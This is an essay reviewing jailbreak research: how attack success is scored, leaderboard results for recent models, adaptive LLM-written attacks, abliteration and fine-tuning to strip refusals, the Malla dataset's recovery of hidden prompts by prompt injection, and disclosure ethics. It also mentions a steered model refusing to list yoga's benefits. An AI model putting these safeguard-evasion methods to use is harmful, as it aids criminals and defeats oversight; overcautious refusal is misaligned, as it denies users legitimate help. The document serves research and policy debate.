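"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores 0. An answer that gets 0.25 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing scores 0.5.

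To check the method, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers on the same scale. On average, the search for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 higher than the people did, while StrongREJECT scored them about 0.01 higher. The phrase search also tended to give higher scores to jailbreaks that people rated lower.

Souly and colleagues think one reason is that jailbreaks make models less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on an uncensored model, which would have answered without them, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also used the jailbreaks to ask GPT-4o harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

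This loss has since shrunk in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. On multiple-choice tests, mostly about biology, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7 per cent. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40 per cent. A criminal can therefore probably get a fact from a strong jailbroken model, but may still get worse results when asking it to build and test a program.

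For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a criminal has gained a new ability.

Researchers still use the phrase search, and its results can still mislead. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to the phrase search, but 2.7 per cent according to an LLM following StrongREJECT's instructions. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed merely translated the request back into English. The 2.7 per cent may be somewhat too low, because nobody compared this LLM's judgements with people's. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found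 that the choice of evaluator can change the conclusion, and that the best evaluators judge separate parts of an answer instead of giving a single overall verdict.

A success rate can also understate the risk if it is based on only one attempt per request. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Over 90 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 per cent. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, without any jailbreak. For half of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that the stricter evaluator judged harmful.

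Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the set-ups differ. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites a study in which automatically generated strings succeeded up to 92.4 per cent of the time against a version of Llama 2. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* reported a 2 per cent success rate for gradient search against a Llama 2 model.

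### How current models do

In July 2026 the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models against widely available jailbreak techniques (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and informal online communities and combined them into 1,500 jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The test requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of these areas.

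| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a big difference. On Grok, 77 per cent of the tester's jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. A person without that expertise could still have found a universal jailbreak cheaply if they had the researchers' software. The $58 covers only the cost of running the search, not of developing it.

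It may still be possible to jailbreak Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol despite the zeros. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because these cost too much to run at this scale. Their automatic evaluator also missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested adaptive attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks, and an answer counted only if at least four of five judging models rated it harmful.

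| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording, keeping the most promising versions | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Repeated attacks on Fable 5 succeeded for about one request in 20. This is consistent with Timm and colleagues, who found no jailbreak that worked on 75 per cent of requests. Trying several approaches may get an attacker one particular answer, but it would be tedious for an attacker who needs thousands.

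The newer Fable 5.1 resisted attacks less well than Fable 5, although Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain some of the difference. Its weaknesses would help fraudsters more than hackers. Single and repeated rewording attacks together succeeded in 13.5 per cent of attempts on requests about fraud and other crime, but in only 1.2 per cent of attempts on cybersecurity requests.

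The combined success rate of these two attacks for Opus 4.8 also depended heavily on how many of the five judges had to agree. It would have been 10.4 per cent if one judge had been enough, and 1.4 per cent if all five had been required to agree.

### Shared prompts and academic attacks on the same models

No published study appears to have tested prompts from criminal forums alongside academic attacks on the same models. Several have used prompts from public websites instead.

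*JailbreakBench* (2024) tested hand-written prompts from the site Jailbreak Chat and three automated attacks on the same four models. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) compared academic methods with some of the most popular prompts contributed by internet users. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, attacks written by another LLM succeeded 50 per cent of the time on two GPT models and 73 per cent on Gemini. Public templates also worked on GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which repeats this comparison, notes that they were distinctive enough for a carefully designed filter to catch.

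Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks from social media and research papers on three models. The most effective were two academic methods in which one LLM attacks another. No method averaged more than 0.74 out of 1 on any model, but someone who tried them all and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. A forum that collects many mediocre jailbreaks could therefore be more useful than any one of them, at least to members who try them all.

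Franco's test is the closest comparison for recent models, because one of its six fixed templates used the kind of role-play that people shared in 2023. The six templates together succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8. Even if all 80 successes came from the role-play template, it would have worked in only about 1 per cent of its attempts. Attacks written by another LLM succeeded far more often.

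This is good evidence that old public templates no longer work on these models, but weaker evidence about what criminals use now, because a jailbreak posted on a forum last week may be nothing like a famous one from 2023. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public prompts they collected because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. They didn't report separate results for techniques from papers and techniques from online communities. Separate results would have made it easier to compare the two.

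### Whether real attackers would bother

Hughes and colleagues say that most empirical academic work on AI and cybercrime consists of laboratory jailbreaking, which they consider a poor guide to criminal practice. They point to the gap in skills and equipment between researchers and criminals, and argue that few criminals will adopt an attack that works but doesn't make their business more profitable.

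Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, had made a similar argument about attacks on machine learning in general, such as attempts to fool spam filters. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used gradients. A security company also described to them some 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old tricks.

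Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that attackers face whole systems, not single models. To reach Facebook users, a spammer had to get past several layers of detection, each combining machine learning with other techniques. Grosse and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, similarly note that researchers often study a model in isolation when companies use it as part of a larger system.

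Researchers had also rarely considered how much money and time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Ignoring time can change which attack looks most efficient. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 requests but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team needed 608 but submitted first. A criminal with little time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

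The paper's title overstates its evidence. Incident reports may not record how an attacker found an input that worked, and the researchers concluded in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection systems, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

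Other researchers reply that defences have to withstand the worst case, including attacks nobody has used yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed why by getting round seven of nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Those seven had looked sound because earlier tests were weaker. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) adds that an attacker with full access to a model can do anything that one with less access can, so testing against the strongest attacker also covers the others.

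This is a good reason for developers to test with powerful attacks, and it would be careless of them to ignore the worst case. It doesn't contradict Hughes and colleagues, who want to know what criminals do now. Police need that information because they would look for the wrong crimes if they treated the worst case as typical.

Criminals also may not need gradients or much skill. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could replace the gradient calculations with random changes and keep whichever worked best. Boundary Point Jailbreaking searches without access to the model's parameters. When Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology, it got past them at least 92 per cent of the time, but it isn't yet a method for beginners, because experienced engineers struggled to rebuild it from the public paper.

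Attacks written by another LLM are much easier to run. Franco's attacking model was an uncensored model of a kind anyone can download, and it ran on local hardware. No human expert guided it, and about half of the successes in repeated attacks on Fable 5 came at the first step. The main obstacle for a forum member would be setting up the software, and criminal sellers have long charged customers for that kind of work.

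Whether criminals would use automated attacks depends on what they earn. Suppose a small scheme makes $300 a week and needs a new jailbreak every week. At FAR.AI's estimated costs, finding one would take 19 per cent of that income for Grok 4.5 and 93 per cent, or $278, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates are for weapons and cyberattacks, and a jailbreak for fraud might cost less. A service with 200 paying customers, about as many as the leaked Mistral wrapper had, could spread the $278 among them at $1.39 each. A subscription seller could therefore afford automated attacks much more easily than an individual fraudster could, although 200 people using the same jailbreak would also give the model's developer more chances to notice it.

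## How ideas pass between researchers and criminals

Ideas pass in both directions, but there is rarely a record of who learned what from whom. When a forum member and an academic use the same trick, one may have copied the other, both may have copied a hobbyist, or each may have thought of it alone. A named source, such as a paper credited by the maker of a tool, is better evidence than similarity, and the best evidence is proof that someone used a published method, prompt or program. Researchers usually say where their material came from, so it is easy to prove what they take from online communities. Criminals seldom say where they got their ideas, and many claims that they learn from research are based on such similarities.

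Gradual persuasion is typical of the methods that forum members and academics share. Con artists have long used it, so neither group needed to learn it from the other.

### From refusal research to forum advice

Abliteration is the best-documented case of research reaching criminal forums. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled refusal. Suppressing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also showed that editing a model's parameters could permanently stop it from refusing, with little effect on its scores in most standard tests.

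Hobbyists quickly turned this research into tools. Two of the researchers had posted early experiments online in 2023, and one public guide to abliteration dates from 4 June 2024, the same month as the paper. By July 2025 Lin and colleagues had counted 548 abliterated models on Hugging Face, nearly 5 per cent of the uncensored models they identified. The makers of 180 of these named the script they had used. They named only six scripts in total, which suggests that a few people who understood the research wrote the code for many others who may never have read it.

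The link to criminals is weaker. Lin and colleagues found 60 uncensored models recommended on criminal forums, but they don't say whether any were abliterated. Abliterated models often have "abliterated" in their names, but none of the four models they list from one forum tutorial does. The forum exchange about scam calls that NPR reported is more direct evidence because it involved an abliteration tool, but it doesn't show that anyone used the tool.

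| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| From the paper to public tools | Lin and colleagues credit refusal research for the method | Named source |
| From the tools to published models | The makers of 180 models name the script they used | Proven use |
| From tools and models to criminal forums | Members recommend uncensored models and, in one exchange, an abliteration tool | Recommendation only |
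| From the forums to a crime | No traced case | None |

This chain doesn't show how much difference the paper made. Arditi and colleagues admit that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models, but argue that it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing them, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues' later figures partly support this argument. They found 1,620 uncensored models made by training or fine-tuning, about three times as many as were made by abliteration.

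But Arditi and colleagues also point out that their method is simpler than fine-tuning and costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. A simple, cheap method is easier to automate. 10a Labs found a surge in new uncensored models after the automatic tool appeared, which suggests that making a method slightly easier can matter a lot once someone builds a tool for it.

Later research has complicated the original finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that models represent them differently. *Minionese* (2026) describes work suggesting that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it, which might help a provider detect jailbreaks on its own servers. Hobbyists didn't need a complete theory, because a method that removes most refusals is good enough for them. *Minionese* also credits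 the 2024 finding as the basis for later defences as well as attacks.

Criminals can also use research that has nothing to do with attacks. Low-rank adaptation is a published way to retrain a model with less computing power by adjusting only a small part of it. Lin and colleagues found 358 uncensored models made with it. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that found online child abuse communities using it to retrain models and get round their restrictions. This is stronger evidence of criminal use than any known for abliteration. But most people use the technique for legitimate work, and a rule against publishing attacks would not have covered it.

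### What researchers take from communities

Researchers have used jailbreaks from public websites and social media in many tests. The results show whether a new attack works better than those people already share, and how well different models resist. For example, Arditi and colleagues compared their method with a standard set of hand-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time on a small Llama 2 model but 42 per cent on a large Qwen model.

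Developers can also train models to refuse such prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls this a promising defence, and reports that the researchers who built JailbreakBench shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing them. This doesn't prove that the companies trained on the material. Training on old prompts may also teach a model to recognise familiar wording without making it much better at resisting new attacks.

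Researchers sometimes borrow tools as well as prompts. Some hobbyists make uncensored models by deleting every refusal from the training data, and they write scripts to find the refusals. Lin and colleagues collected eight of these scripts, extracted 227 phrases that models use when they refuse, and used those phrases to test uncensored models for safeguards.

### The release of Malla's data

For *Malla*, Lin and colleagues gathered 182 jailbreak prompts and put them in an open online repository. Three came from the source code of criminal services, and 127 were visible on the web pages of free public projects. The owners of other projects that misused LLMs had hidden the remaining 52. The researchers recovered these with a published attack, a type of prompt injection that makes a chatbot reveal its instructions. They tested the attack on 143 projects whose prompts they could already see,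 and it worked on 93 per cent.

Lin and colleagues say in an appendix that, besides jailbreaks, their release contains 45 harmful requests, mostly taken from sellers' advertisements, with the answers that the services and projects gave. It also contains nearly 34,000 pairs of requests and answers from six models. Some of the answers contain malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. Anyone can download this material, though the researchers ask readers not to misuse it. They also say that the release "does not raise any ethical concerns", which is hard to reconcile with their warning against misuse.

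The prompts are most obviously useful to people who build safety filters. Lin and colleagues recommend using them because developers can check which prompts a filter misses and add those to its training data. These developers could have copied the 127 visible prompts themselves, but probably not the hidden ones, so the hidden prompts help them most. The hidden prompts are also the most useful to someone who wants to start a similar service, because they show how competitors instructed their chatbots. A beginner mainly saves time searching for prompts.

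The prompts are now much less useful to both researchers and criminals. They date from 2023, and *Malla* appeared at a conference in August 2024. Most of the projects used GPT-3.5, whose November 2023 version already resisted most shared jailbreaks. Old prompts can still work on old open-weight models, but anyone who can run such a model can usually get an uncensored one instead.

The answers stay useful longer than the prompts, because a phishing email still works after a provider blocks the prompt that produced it. The researchers' own tests showed that much of this material was poor. Other academics need the answers to check those tests, but Lin and colleagues could have limited access to people who signed an agreement, as Hughes and colleagues' research centre does with its forum posts.

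The only clear case of someone reusing the release is Lin and colleagues' later study of uncensored models, which used 145 search terms from the repository to filter forum listings. No comparable evidence has emerged that a criminal or an AI company used the prompts.

### Why hobbyists stand in between

Hughes and colleagues explain why criminals seldom invent such methods themselves. Unlike a legitimate start-up, a criminal one has no major outside investors to fund it while it works on an unproven idea, and no institution protects it from competitors who prey on it. The police may shut it down, and legitimate technology companies often hire the people it needs. Even the people behind EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that organised criminals used, mostly adapted existing technology.

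Hobbyists face fewer of these pressures. Their methods don't need to make money, and many can work openly because what they do is legal. Some are skilled enough to turn a paper into a program that other people can run, and they publish these programs on public websites, where criminals can find them.

EscapeGPT, a service covered in *Malla* that cost about $65 a month, shows how little a criminal seller may add to a public jailbreak. When Lin and colleagues tried to recover its hidden prompt, they found instructions for the model to play an evil adviser, much like a jailbreak already posted on a public website. The seller's name also resembled a phrase in the public version. The seller probably copied the idea, though nobody has proved it.

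### When publishing helps attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing research will increase misuse or reduce it. Under this framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

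A newly published idea is most useful to skilled readers, who can write the code themselves. Published code helps people who can't, and a finished model helps people who can't afford to train one. Researchers can therefore publish a finding without publishing everything they made.

Most members of criminal forums probably couldn't have turned Arditi and colleagues' paper into a working tool. The hobbyists had enough skill to do so, and their tools then helped people with much less. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that even a paper without code often leads others to make its ideas easier to use. Researchers who ask only whether criminals will read their paper are therefore likely to underestimate the risk.

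Shevlane and Dafoe also reject two common excuses for publishing: another team will soon publish the same thing, and the paper adds only a little to what is already known. If every team reasons this way, the field publishes everything, and the small additions build up. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. Arditi and colleagues come close to the second excuse when they defend publishing by saying that people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

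Publishing an attack method is still defensible if attackers already have one that is nearly as good. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publishing does less harm when attackers would get the knowledge anyway. But it is hard to judge whether an existing method is nearly as good. Hobbyists had already been fine-tuning uncensored models for over a year, yet many still took up abliteration.

### Where the comparison with software fails

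People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker, wait for a fix, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often improves security. The maker can often fix the flaw completely within weeks, and updates spread automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so secrecy would have achieved little.

AI researchers have borrowed these arguments. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students then built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the arguments may not apply to AI, because a weakness in how people trust each other is much harder to fix than a weakness in a program. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases".

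Their paper predates ChatGPT and concerns people who misuse AI against others, rather than people who attack a model's safeguards. It also leaves out the wider benefits of open science. But its comparison also applies to jailbreaks. A closed model is partly like ordinary software because its provider can change it for everyone at once, though the fix is less certain.

Telling the developer of an open-weight model about an attack before publishing it gives the developer time to improve the next version, but no way to protect the copies people already have. Locks have a similar problem. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only simple and complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

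People who favour publishing can reasonably reply that, even if nobody can fix the old copies, governments and companies need to know that refusals don't protect an open-weight model. They can then decide which models to release, and developers can look for other protections. Arditi and colleagues similarly argue that agreement among scientists about the limits of safeguards should inform policy. If researchers had kept the weakness secret, the public might have trusted a safeguard that hobbyists could remove.

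Those who favour restraint can answer that this requires publishing the finding, not a working program. Arditi and colleagues released their code, which made the result easier for other researchers to check and saved hobbyists some work. The finding was so simple that hobbyists would probably have managed without the code. The experiment with Boundary Point Jailbreaking suggests that withholding code is more worthwhile for complicated attacks.

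### What researchers do now

Researchers follow no common rule on whom to tell about an attack or what to withhold, and recent papers differ on both. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) was submitted while the researchers were still discussing the problems with OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, to which they had sent technical reports in January 2026. They nevertheless provided a database of attack features and prompt templates so that others could reproduce the work. Notice helps only if the companies have time to act on it, and a fixed waiting period would have made that more likely.

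Notifying a company can also be difficult, as it was with *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026). The researchers used OpenAI's content-reporting form in May 2026, and support staff thanked them and passed the findings on. But they found no similar way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, so they emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared on the company's papers, and one answered. They said they were withholding their findings for now to give the companies time, though the paper's title already reveals the general type of attack.

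*ADVERSA* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its author notified no company, because the general ways of framing the requests were already public, but withheld the exact prompts from publication and offered them to researchers on request. These decisions are somewhat inconsistent. If the exact wording would help an attacker, it would also help a provider block it, and sending it privately would have taken little effort.

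*REPRO* (October 2026) describes software that searches for jailbreaks automatically. The researchers released the code and will share the attacks they found with any affected company that asks. They intend to notify companies before submitting any future paper that contains new kinds of attack. They call their policy "an ongoing judgment rather than a settled one". Keeping the original attacks private offers limited protection, because anyone with the code can generate new ones.

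Some researchers expect publication to help defenders more than attackers. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) released its attack method in the hope that others would build better defences, while admitting that people could misuse its examples. Publication could help protect a closed model if its provider reads the paper and acts on it. It is harder to justify for an open-weight model, unless the paper also helps developers make the next model safer.

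Restricting access has drawbacks too. If only large AI companies and approved academics can see an attack, a small company that runs its own chatbot can't test for it, and outsiders can't check whether a provider has fixed it. A provider could also delay a fix indefinitely if researchers never published. Supporters of restraint can reply that researchers can release more later but can't take back what they have published. Researchers could publish the general finding, give the exact prompts to affected providers, and let other researchers apply for the rest. A deadline for publishing would keep pressure on the provider to fix the problem, as it does with ordinary software.

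*From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, calls for a "comprehensive regulatory framework to guide and constrain" such research. Universities and conferences could enforce these rules on their members and authors. It would be much harder to enforce them on hobbyists who publish free tools under pseudonyms, and these hobbyists did much of the work of turning refusal research into tools that forum members could recommend.
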